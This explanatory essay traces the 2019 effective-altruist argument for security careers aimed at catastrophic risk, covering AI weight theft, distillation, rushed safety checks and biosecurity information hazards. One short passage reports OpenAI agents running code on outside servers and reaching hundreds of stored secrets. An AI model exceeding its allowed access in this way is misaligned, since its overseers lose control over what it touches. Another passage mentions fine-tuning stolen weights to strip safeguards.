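# The early effective-altruist case for information security careers

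## What did the 2019 case for security careers say?

Information security, or infosec, is the work of preventing unauthorised people from reading, altering or destroying information and the systems that hold it. In June 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that some people who want to prevent worldwide disasters should look into becoming security specialists. They expected AI developers and biosecurity researchers to hold information that hostile governments would want, and they expected a shortage of people able and willing to guard it.

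In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), Open Philanthropy used the term global catastrophic risk (GCR) for risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to extinction. Its staff guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new technology such as engineered pathogens or intelligent machines posed more of this risk than asteroids or volcanoes did. They also saw reason to expect too little prevention, because the events are unlikely and unprecedented, and the harm would fall on everyone, so no single government or company has enough incentive to pay. At the time, they found only a few small organisations working on such risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year.

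### How effective altruists compared careers

The proposal came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. According to GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The non-profit 80,000 Hours, founded in 2012 and named after the rough number of hours in a career, researches jobs and recommends the ones it thinks do the most good.

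Both organisations start from the problem and only then get to the job. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving lists three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (whether others already give it enough attention) and tractability (whether more money would bring progress). 80,000 Hours uses the same three, calls them scale, neglectedness and solvability, and credits Coefficient Giving with creating the framework. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours defines them so that they multiply together:

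good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The three brackets are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness matters because an extra person adds proportionally more to a small field. One more person adds 10% to the effort if ten people already work on a problem, but only 0.1% if a thousand do, so other things equal, the newcomer to the smaller field does a hundred times as much good. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so a field with ten full-time staff scores 10 for neglectedness and one with a thousand scores 6.

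80,000 Hours gives two warnings about the method, and both matter for security. The first is that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one. Information security as a whole is a large, well-paid industry, and it looks neglected only if one counts just the work meant to reduce catastrophic risk. The second is that neglect is a good sign only where other people have bad reasons for staying away. An AI company has a clear commercial reason to protect its own secrets, so anyone who calls its security neglected has to explain why the company will not pay for enough of it.

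To compare jobs, 80,000 Hours's *What should you look for in a job?* treats the good someone does in a role as roughly the product of what the role makes possible and personal fit, meaning the person's chance of excelling at it. Someone twice as good at the job therefore does about twice as much good. 80,000 Hours also considers career capital, which is the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that a job leaves a person with, and advises keeping a fallback in case a risky choice fails.

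Another idea behind the case was replaceability. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations seems to save a hundred lives, but if she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have performed most of them. Her real contribution is the difference between the two cases. In 80,000 Hours' early days, its staff sometimes implied that this difference was typically near zero. The organisation apologised for that in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Employers often cannot fill a skilled job at the salary on offer, in which case the person who takes it displaces nobody. Where there is a second candidate, the first is often a much better fit. By 2019, the question for a would-be altruist was therefore how hard it would be for an employer to hire someone else as good. On this reasoning, an employer that had searched for over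 a year without hiring anyone was a strong lead.

### Who wrote it, and when

Open Philanthropy was such an employer. Since February 2018 it had been trying and failing to hire a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote from that experience. Zabel posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 20 June 2019. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Claire Zabel*, she ran the grantmaker's work on building the field of catastrophic risk from 2018 and oversaw its biosecurity team in 2018 and 2019. Muehlhauser had joined as a research analyst in 2015, according to the staff page *Luke Muehlhauser*, after heading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Neither biography includes a security job, and one of the authors admitted in the comments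 under the post to being "hardly an expert".

They said that the post did not represent an official position of Open Philanthropy. They shared drafts and thanked staff at 80,000 Hours, OpenAI, MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and five individuals, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the security specialist Jeffrey Ladish. Most of these reviewers already worked on the risks in question, so their help is weak evidence that the argument would have persuaded an outsider. The Centre for Effective Altruism later gave the post first place in its forum prize for that month. They asked it to donate the $999 prize because Open Philanthropy did not let its grantmakers take money from its own grantees.

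AI developers had only begun to withhold models. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. In May it released a somewhat larger one and called the approach "staged release". OpenAI said it feared spam and deceptive text and did not mention theft, but withholding a model gives others a reason to steal it.

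### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning fits into five premises.

1. As AI improves, governments and others will mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on the leading AI projects to steal their work. Successful theft would raise the risk of catastrophe, by putting powerful AI in reckless hands and by speeding up races between developers.
2. People who study how to prevent engineered pandemics produce information that could help someone cause one. States with biological weapons programmes would want it, and states are also the most capable hackers.
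3. Experts able to protect such information are scarce, and organisations working on catastrophic risk struggle to attract the ones who exist.
4. More likely than not, there will be dozens of security jobs focused on catastrophic risk within ten years.
5. People who train for those jobs and miss them will still have a skill that employers want and pay well for.

Zabel and Muehlhauser concluded from these points that security was "worth further exploring" as a career for people focused on catastrophic risk. They hoped that, if further study supported the basic reasoning, people who might suit the work would seriously consider it.

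Not every premise has to be true for the 2019 case to hold. AI theft and dangerous biology are separate reasons to think the stakes are high, and a reader who accepted only one could still reach the conclusion, though with fewer jobs to aim at. The scarcity of experts matters more. If an AI company could buy adequate protection on the open market, an altruist who took the job would be doing useful work that somebody else would have done. The claim about AI is therefore conditional: a member of a security team could do a lot of good if they were better than their replacement, or better informed about what makes advanced AI dangerous. The forecast of jobs and the fallback career mainly address the individual's worry about spending years training for a handful of posts and ending up with nothing.

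The third premise also assumes that motive matters, and much of the case depends on this assumption. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected someone who already cared about catastrophic risk to be more useful than an equally able and experienced professional who did not. Such a person might focus on defending against states, think more about the problems peculiar to AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), work more readily with academics and think tanks, and be comfortable with forecasting and explicit cost-effectiveness estimates. They also expected that person to mind the job's drawbacks less. These guesses are reasonable, but Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no example of a motivated specialist outperforming an indifferent one, and in 2019 there were probably too few motivated specialists to provide one.

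The rest of their evidence varied. They argued from reasoning about AI theft, and reported that "as far as we know" theirs was a common view among people who had studied such questions for several years, though those people still disagreed about the details and the size of the different risks. They cited public statements about state weapons programmes and private conversations with people in national security for their claims about biology. Their evidence of scarcity was their own failed search and what senior security professionals had told them. They based the forecast of jobs on judgement rather than calculation.

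The case does not establish solvability, one of the factors in the 80,000 Hours formula. Zabel and Muehlhauser called security against states "very important but potentially very challenging" and did not argue that a good team could keep a determined government out. A few months later, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised that doubt with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in an interview published as *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States* (Wiblin and Harris 2019). Schneier granted that attack is easier than defence, and that an agency like America's NSA would get into any particular computer it wanted to. But he said that even a government has a budget and a long list of targets, so it helps to make break-ins more expensive. He thought Google had probably made itself secure against most states after intrusions by both China and the NSA. His answer only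 partly resolves the doubt, because a leading AI project might be near the top of a government's list, where the added expense would be least likely to deter an attack.

The 2019 case also listed other uses for security skills, separate from its main argument. Some researchers thought that the way security professionals think would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Others wanted people with security training to study what happens when AI automates hacking and defence. A third group hoped that rival AI projects could use cryptography to check on one another, for instance with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The last idea was credited to Miles Brundage, who also worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

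### The job they had in mind

"Security" covers many occupations, and readers of the post were unsure which ones the authors meant. One commenter had hired consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter said that $200 an hour or more would get someone to explain how to encrypt a cloud server, and suggested that the authors might want people who could invent new cryptographic methods or turn theories of international relations into security protocols.

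One of the authors replied that the role was closer to what companies sometimes call a security officer. The officer starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they would get in. If a researcher studies how well existing countermeasures would cope with different pathogens and writes down the weak points, the officer might name a state weapons programme as the likeliest thief, pick out the few documents it would most want, and consider whether it would target the researcher's laptop, a colleague's email or the firm that runs the backups. The officer then designs defences to match, some of them custom-made, finds out how much inconvenience staff will accept, since people work around rules that get in their way, and trains them to use the resulting system. The officer also maintains and audits the system, and tells researchers how much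 protection is feasible so that they can decide which lines of work are too dangerous to pursue.

A junior analyst usually monitors systems that others designed, works within one organisation, and deals with the attackers that most firms face. Open Philanthropy wanted one officer to serve both itself and a range of grantees with quite different needs, and to consider attackers that most firms can ignore. Experienced candidates had not readily adapted their standard methods to this work. Open Philanthropy had also tried a few consultants, who had not met its needs. The officer might hand the cloud servers to a contractor. The author added that new cryptography might be useful in some cases but was not the typical work.

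This description makes the scarcity claim much narrower. Zabel and Muehlhauser had failed to find a senior generalist who was discreet enough to trust with the weak points of several organisations and willing to take an unusual job with little prestige in the profession. They were not reporting a shortage of people who could secure an ordinary office network.

### The person they had in mind, and their doubts

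The 2019 case described the path as most promising for people who already had a technical background, could train fairly quickly, and would be interested in security even if they never got a job in catastrophic risk. It also called for discretion, comfort with confidential work over long periods, and a "security mindset". Schneier explained this mindset to Wiblin and Harris with the example of a toy ant farm from his childhood, which came with a card that a child could fill in with an address so that the company would post a tube of ants there. Most people think this is neat, he said, but a hacker notices that the company will send live ants to any address.

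The authors guessed that the best place to train was a top team in industry, such as Google's, "or maybe" a government agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. People they had consulted disagreed about this. One commenter with security experience doubted that junior government posts offered good mentors or much variety. One author replied that they had written "maybe" for roughly those reasons, but that a security clearance might give access to classified knowledge about defending against state attackers.

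Zabel and Muehlhauser attached substantial caveats to their case. They expected the training to be very challenging, but did not know what it would involve or how many of those who tried would succeed, so they were "especially wary of making strong recommendations". They had not looked closely into how best to pursue the path and told readers to do their own research. They wrote that nobody should switch without being comfortable with the risk of finding no directly relevant job within the next couple of years. When asked how much talent the work required, one of them said the requirement was closer to not having struggled with school mathematics than to having an extremely rare gift, which makes the field sound more open than the rest of the post does.

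Zabel and Muehlhauser also used the post to recruit, linking to a form for interested readers that staff at both 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy could see. 80,000 Hours was considering its own research into the career, and later adopted the path much more firmly than Zabel and Muehlhauser had. It announced in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) that security was now among the careers it rated highest for impact.

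Later advocates also relied on the claim that better security is worth having whatever one thinks the main danger from AI is. The 2019 post only implies this. Its authors gave reasons from two fields of risk and noted that someone on an AI company's security team could also help it guard against accidents, but they never argued that the case holds whichever risk one fears most. Wiblin came a little closer that October when he told Schneier that security offered plenty of other ways to do good even if the AI and biology scenarios "don't pan out". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, stated the claim explicitly in a later interview, which 80,000 Hours excerpted in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that whichever AI risk worries you, you do not want just anyone to be able to steal a system and retrain it, so security seemed to him "quite robustly important".

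## Would stolen AI systems make a catastrophe more likely?

In one long sentence and a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser gave two reasons why stolen AI systems might make a catastrophe more likely. A malicious or careless group might steal a leading AI system and be the first to use it. Theft, or the fear of it, might also lead the system's developer to release it too early. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and events since 2019 have affected them differently.

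### From theft to disaster

Much of a modern AI model's value is in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying its weights costs very little. In remarks that 80,000 Hours excerpted, Karnofsky pointed out that a thief could run the model without paying to train it. The thief could also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to undo whatever the developer had done to make it behave well.

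Theft would make a catastrophe more likely only if several conditions were met. The attacker must get into the developer's systems, copy the weights and find enough computers to run them. The attacker must also want to do harm, or at least be less careful than the developer, and must have had no other quick way to get an equally good model. For example, a spy agency that copied the weights but never ran them would have committed a serious crime, but it would not have made a pandemic more likely. The 2019 post did not discuss whether attackers could get a comparable model in other ways, and by 2026 this had become the weakest part of the argument.

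Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about who would be *first* to deploy AGI or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. This focus fits the worry that the first group to deploy such a system will gain lasting power, or will lose control of it before anyone has learned how to keep control. It fits ordinary misuse less well, because a group that wanted help with a weapon could do the same damage even if others had deployed such a system earlier.

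A developer that is far ahead of its rivals has time to test a system at length before releasing it, but the risk of theft may make it hurry. In their footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser added that even a project with a comfortable lead will probably spend more on checks if its leaders are "confident the technology won't be stolen while those checks are conducted". Leaders who expect a theft may cut the checks short even if none happens.

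### The argument about haste in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a project finishes training a model 12 months before its nearest rival could build an equal one, and plans six months of safety checks. If nobody steals the model, the project finishes the checks and releases it six months before the rival could match it.

Now suppose the rival steals the weights on the day training ends and needs one month to get the copy working. The developer's lead falls from 12 months to one. The developer can release an under-tested model after one month of checks and skip the other five, or it can finish all six months while the rival releases an under-tested copy five months earlier.

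Fear alone can have much the same effect. Say the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that someone has already taken the weights without its noticing. Its expected lead is still long:

0.75 × 12 months + 0.25 × 1 month = 9.25 months

The average lead is well over the six months needed for the checks, but the actual lead is 12 months if there has been no theft and one month if there has. Completing the checks carries a one-in-four risk of coming second, and stopping after a month avoids that risk. Leaders who are determined to be first will stop after a month, and in three cases out of four they will have given up five months of testing because of a theft that never happened. A security team helps by making theft less likely and by giving the leaders good grounds for believing that none has occurred, partly by detecting intruders.

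The example also shows why imperfect security can be worth having. If the defences hold for five months after training ends, and the thief needs another month to get the copy running, the developer can finish all six months of checks by then. Karnofsky likewise said that better security might not stop a state, but would make it spend more, take more risks and wait longer, and that "months can be a very big deal" with very powerful systems.

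This argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the developer would spend its lead on safety rather than on building the next product, and Zabel and Muehlhauser said only that it "probably" would. The second is that the thief is the only rival who matters. If an honest competitor is three months behind, a developer that wants to be first has only three months for checks even without a theft, so preventing the theft saves two months of testing instead of five.

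### How hard an AI project is to protect

The 2019 post hardly described what attacks on AI projects would look like. Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim supplied much of that detail in 2022. Ladish, who had commented on drafts of the 2019 post, was by then on the security team at the AI company Anthropic, and Heim worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI. Muehlhauser gave feedback on their piece, so it is more an extension of the original argument than an independent check on it.

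Ladish and Heim began with the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in. Their example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. The paper describing it had 31 authors. Each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The code usually runs on rented cloud servers, other systems collect and clean the data, and a public interface lets customers send requests. All of this depends on software that the AI company did not write, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which alone has more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker might get in through a flaw in any of these parts, a browser add-on that copies source code, or a help-desk worker who resets a password for the wrong caller. They considered people generally the weakest part of the system.

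Ladish and Heim also explained why governments might try to steal AI systems. Some systems could be useful to armies, for instance as hacking tools. AI companies had raised more than $200 billion in investment, which made their secrets attractive to states that practise industrial espionage. They worried most that governments might come to see AGI as they had once seen nuclear weapons, and fear that a rival would get it first. That belief would be dangerous even if it were wrong. Ladish and Heim expected chip makers, software suppliers and even AI policy researchers to become targets too, since spies often reach a well-guarded organisation through a less guarded one.

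Their evidence that such attacks succeed came from past breaches, some of them from a list that Muehlhauser had compiled:

- Chinese hackers went after more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs.
- Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli firm sold to governments, could take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.
- In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers tricked a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others.
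- In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, which may also have consisted largely of teenagers, broke into Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips.

These cases show that large, rich organisations can lose valuable secrets, but not how often, because nobody compiles a list of failed attacks. Pegasus supports the view that a determined government will get in, whereas ordinary good practice might have prevented the Twitter and Nvidia intrusions or made them much harder. Ladish and Heim similarly thought that an AI project could keep out ordinary criminals with a difficult but manageable effort, but that keeping out a state would take an extraordinary one. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had failed to keep its secrets despite enormous stakes.

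One commenter doubted that even an extraordinary effort would be enough. The commenter thought AI labs could probably shut out most attackers, but that the best-resourced states had too many ways in, including bribed insiders and compromised suppliers, and would at least get the source code. In the commenter's view, stopping those states would require treaties or deterrence. Another commenter thought that even the largest technology companies could not stop a motivated attacker linked to one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Ladish replied that an ordinary small or medium company could not stop such an attacker, but that it might be possible with the right resources. He called this an untested hypothesis worth testing, because many plans for developing AGI safely would fail if nobody could secure it.

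That is a better reason to find out than to expect success. Wiblin pressed the doubt further with Karnofsky, suggesting that the greatest security effort in history might raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a country like China could easily afford. Karnofsky answered that such a difficult operation can go wrong, perhaps several times, and that each failure delays the theft. He also distinguished stealing a model from stealing it undetected, since a thief who expects punishment may not try. He doubted that states could always take a model within a week without being noticed, but he had no data to settle the question.

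### Do AI secrets last long enough to protect?

Schneier raised a different objection in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. He said that AI developers published their methods but kept their training data and finished models secret, and he did not think those secrets would last. He argued that a company should assume its work will get out, and that security "will come from moving fast", because today's best system "won't be state of the art six months from now".

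This has held up well as a description of the industry. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart in late 2026. It also makes sense as commercial advice, because a thief gains little from stealing last year's product if customers want this year's.

Relying on speed for protection is a poor answer to Zabel and Muehlhauser, because they feared that developers would move fast. In the worked example, the developer could stay ahead of the thief by skipping the checks and starting on a more powerful model, but then nobody would have tested anything. An outdated model can also remain dangerous. If it can help someone design a pathogen, it can still do so after a better model appears. Schneier was not really weighing these possibilities. He told Wiblin that he was "not really worried about AI" and considered near-term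 problems more important.

Karnofsky's reply to the doubts about states still borrows from Schneier. Karnofsky valued delay partly because a developer could have a better system by the time a thief got hold of the current one. That helps only if the developer keeps advancing, and under the 2019 argument the developer is supposed to spend some of that time on checks. Security and speed can partly substitute for each other, and the case for security is strongest for a developer that wants to slow down.

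### What thieves have taken so far

Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted increasingly sophisticated attacks by states and others. By December 2026, the publicly known incidents included leaks, insider theft and break-ins, but no theft of a leading model's weights by a state.

The clearest loss of weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA models in early 2023. Meta shared the models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights online for anyone to download. Because Meta had chosen to distribute them fairly widely, the leak is weak evidence of how well a company can guard a model it keeps to itself, but it does show that nobody can recall weights once they are out.

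The same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. According to *The New York Times*, the hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built its models. The newspaper first reported the breach in July 2024, more than a year after it happened, and OpenAI had not announced it. If a breach like this can stay hidden from the public for so long, the absence of known weight thefts is only moderately reassuring. A state that had copied a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the company might not know about it.

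The best-documented theft took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined the company in May 2019, a month before the post appeared. He began taking confidential files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages, which prosecutors said described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models, and included material on chips. He did not take the models themselves. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 he was found guilty at trial of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

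In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret counts but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The US government still treated the matter as serious, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

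The case partly supports the 2019 argument, because someone stole important AI technology from one of the companies that Schneier considered best defended against governments, and did it without sophisticated hacking. But the court found no proof that a state was behind the theft, which weakens the argument. The theft of thousands of pages by such simple means also suggests that the hard part of the job may be watching trusted employees, a task the post hardly mentions.

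A second insider case involved OpenAI. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recorder hidden behind a television in a conference room, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer the following week, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint did not explain what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. Prosecutors later argued for detention by citing "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. That is not an allegation that a government sent the engineer. The charge was still unproven.

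The post did not foresee intrusions by AI agents. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents ran code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets.

These incidents confirm that AI companies hold things other people want and sometimes fail to protect them, but they do not confirm the more specific forecast of escalating state attacks on the leading projects. Good defences, undetected thefts and a lack of serious attempts would all produce the same public record.

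### Where the defences stand

In 2024 the research institute RAND published a study of how to secure model weights. It listed 38 ways of attacking them and described five levels of security, from one that could stop amateurs to one that might withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no one could yet reach the top level and that getting there would need help from governments, which gave a provisional answer to Ladish's untested hypothesis.

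Two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, publicly delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly because its security was not good enough. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

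The delay shows that Anthropic still considered the protection of its model weights unfinished more than seven years after the post. It does not show how easily someone could steal the models, because Anthropic did not say what standard it had fallen short of or which attackers it had in mind.

The delay also complicates Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument about haste, because they expected the risk of theft to make developers hurry, and here it contributed to Anthropic slowing down. Both effects are possible because a developer has a reason to rush once it has a model that someone might steal, but if it foresees this, it can wait to create the model until it can guard it. Few companies will wait if they would lose their position by doing so. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures,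 Anthropic gave up between 12% and 23% of such a lead.

### Copying a model without breaking in

In 2022 a commenter asked Ladish and Heim which secrets were worth keeping, since AI researchers published most of their methods and others had already built open versions of OpenAI's systems. Ladish answered that companies were becoming more cautious about publishing. Companies did become more cautious, but rivals found another way to learn from the models those companies kept private.

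That way was distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities for less money than training from scratch. The technique is well established and often legitimate, according to Just Security. It becomes contentious when a competitor collects the answers through fake accounts and disguises what it is doing. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, Fox News reported. In April 2026 Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models.

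In September, the US government made the accusation official when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. It named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that the companies had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 and had collected billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that the models produce. The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known about the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reported that they called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies developed models.

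The accusation supports part of the 2019 premise, since rivals went to great lengths to get American AI and, if the agencies are right, a government knew. But the 2019 remedy does not fit this problem well. Distillation uses the answers a company sells to anyone who opens an account, so it works even if the weights are perfectly secure. Stopping it means spotting suspicious customers among millions of ordinary ones, which is closer to detecting bank fraud than to keeping spies out of a network. Distillation may also help explain why no state theft of weights has come to light, since a rival that can get much of what it wants by querying the model has less reason to risk a break-in, though this is speculative.

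A distilled model is still less valuable than a stolen one. A developer that distills a model needs its own base model and computers, and gets only the abilities that show up in the answers it collects. Stolen weights would give it the whole model at once. Either route could produce a model without the original's safeguards. Anthropic argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep them, and a thief could train them out of a stolen copy.

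Companies can also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced such models, and that researchers say this is narrowing the gap with the United States. Reckless users can get these models without stealing them, and security teams can't prevent it. For small groups without the skill to steal from a major AI company, open-weight models are probably a more important source of dangerous abilities than stolen ones.

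This limits what a security team can achieve, but its work still helps. Suppose a private model becomes able to give serious help with a biological weapon in January, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in October. Preventing theft keeps that ability from outsiders for nine months, provided the developer's own safeguards hold, and others can use the time to prepare. After October, the security of the private model no longer matters for that danger. Guarding a system therefore delays when others have something equivalent, whereas the 2019 post gives the impression that a well-guarded system stays out of the wrong hands.

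The argument about haste depends on how far these other routes have already shortened the lead. The example in the table is again the developer that plans six months of checks and wants to release first, with the same assumption that a theft would leave it one month ahead.

| Lead without theft | Checks it has time for | Checks after a theft | Checks lost to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
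| 8 months | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |

Distillation can cut the developer's lead from 12 months to eight without making theft any less harmful, because the developer still has time for all its checks. Once the lead drops below six months, the developer is already cutting checks to keep up with lawful competition, so preventing theft saves fewer checks as the lead shrinks.

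Amodei's estimates put the industry in two parts of this table. The lead over Chinese developers is 6 to 12 months, long enough for a theft to eliminate the full five months of checks. The lead over other American companies is only a few months, so much of that testing time is lost even without a theft. A security team at a leading company therefore protects more testing time if American developers can agree to slow down together, or governments can require them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation to pace the development of the most advanced AI, which would move the industry toward such a slowdown.

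Protecting the weights might still not preserve enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thought an international agreement was probably necessary. If he is right, even perfect protection of the weights would preserve only a small part of the time needed. But that protection would matter a great deal if a few more months of testing would catch the most dangerous faults. Nobody has yet shown which of these is closer to the truth.

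## Did biological research need people who could keep secrets?

The other half of the 2019 case concerned people who study how to prevent deliberate pandemics. They rarely hold anything that would sell for as much as a leading AI model, but a few pages of their documents on where a country's defences are weak might help someone plan an attack. Such material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread.

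In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser explained that they meant desk research. The specialist they had in mind would therefore protect reports, laptops and email. They considered laboratory work on pathogens substantially riskier, and thought it needed expertise in biosafety as well as security.

Zabel and Muehlhauser also said that fear of leaks was already hampering what Open Philanthropy and its grantees could study. Security therefore has a second benefit, even if no spy ever tries to get in, because researchers who trust their systems can take on questions they would otherwise avoid. They gave no example of a study dropped for this reason, so it is hard to judge how much work was being lost. The problem affected the research they cared about most. Information hazards matter little for natural outbreaks, but Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that human-caused outbreaks, especially those caused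 by states, made up much of the risk of a global biological catastrophe.

### Weapons programmes and hackers

For the premise to hold, some governments must want biological weapons and be willing to hack biologists. Most of the public evidence for weapons programmes comes from the US State Department. The biological weapons section of its 2018 report on arms control treaties covered only Russia, and the August 2019 edition added other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). From 2021 the department's reports stated that Russia maintained an offensive programme. By 2025 they also stated that North Korea had a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department was more guarded about China and Iran.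 According to the Washington Times (2025), it found that China's military was continuing biological research with potential military uses, partly with the help of AI, and it had concerns about whether Iran was complying with the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

These are one government's accusations, and most of the evidence behind them is secret. Zabel and Muehlhauser cited the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, but its entry on China now relies on the same State Department reports and so adds little independent support.

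There is also evidence that states hack biologists. In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, to the United States, where he faces nine charges over computer break-ins between February 2020 and June 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. Prosecutors allege that China's Ministry of State Security directed the theft of COVID-19 research. The Record reported that the alleged targets included American universities, immunologists and virologists.

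If the charges are true, a government was hacking virologists within eight months of the post. The alleged targets were working on vaccines, treatments and tests, which any government would want during a pandemic, so the case shows that a biologist can be a target for a capable state but not that a state was looking for help with a weapon.

### Schneier and Wiblin on dangerous ideas

In an October 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Robert Wiblin suggested to Bruce Schneier that people who want to prevent the misuse of biology perhaps should not even write a list of worst cases, because someone might steal it.

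Schneier rejected this completely. He used to run a yearly contest on his blog for the most frightening disaster plot, and readers wrote to tell him not to give terrorists ideas. He told Wiblin that "ideas are the easiest thing in the world to get," whereas execution is hard. He also thought secrecy did harm because it stopped well-meaning people from thinking about a danger while attackers carried on.

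Wiblin replied that a world-class synthetic biologist might think of something others had missed, and that delaying those others by "5 or 10 years" could be worthwhile. Schneier guessed that the delay would be two to three weeks, and that a science fiction writer had probably published the idea two decades earlier. Wiblin then narrowed the question to the most dangerous thing ten people with some biological training could actually do. Schneier accepted that someone could invent a scenario obscure enough to keep quiet about, but said that anyone whose safety depends on nobody having a certain idea is not safe. When Wiblin asked whether biology might differ from computing in this respect, Schneier guessed that people would wish it did and be disappointed.

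Neither Schneier nor Wiblin had evidence for his number. They were also partly discussing different things, since Schneier was talking about ideas and Wiblin had moved on to workable methods by the end. If execution is the hard part, as Schneier said, then information that makes execution easier is worth guarding.

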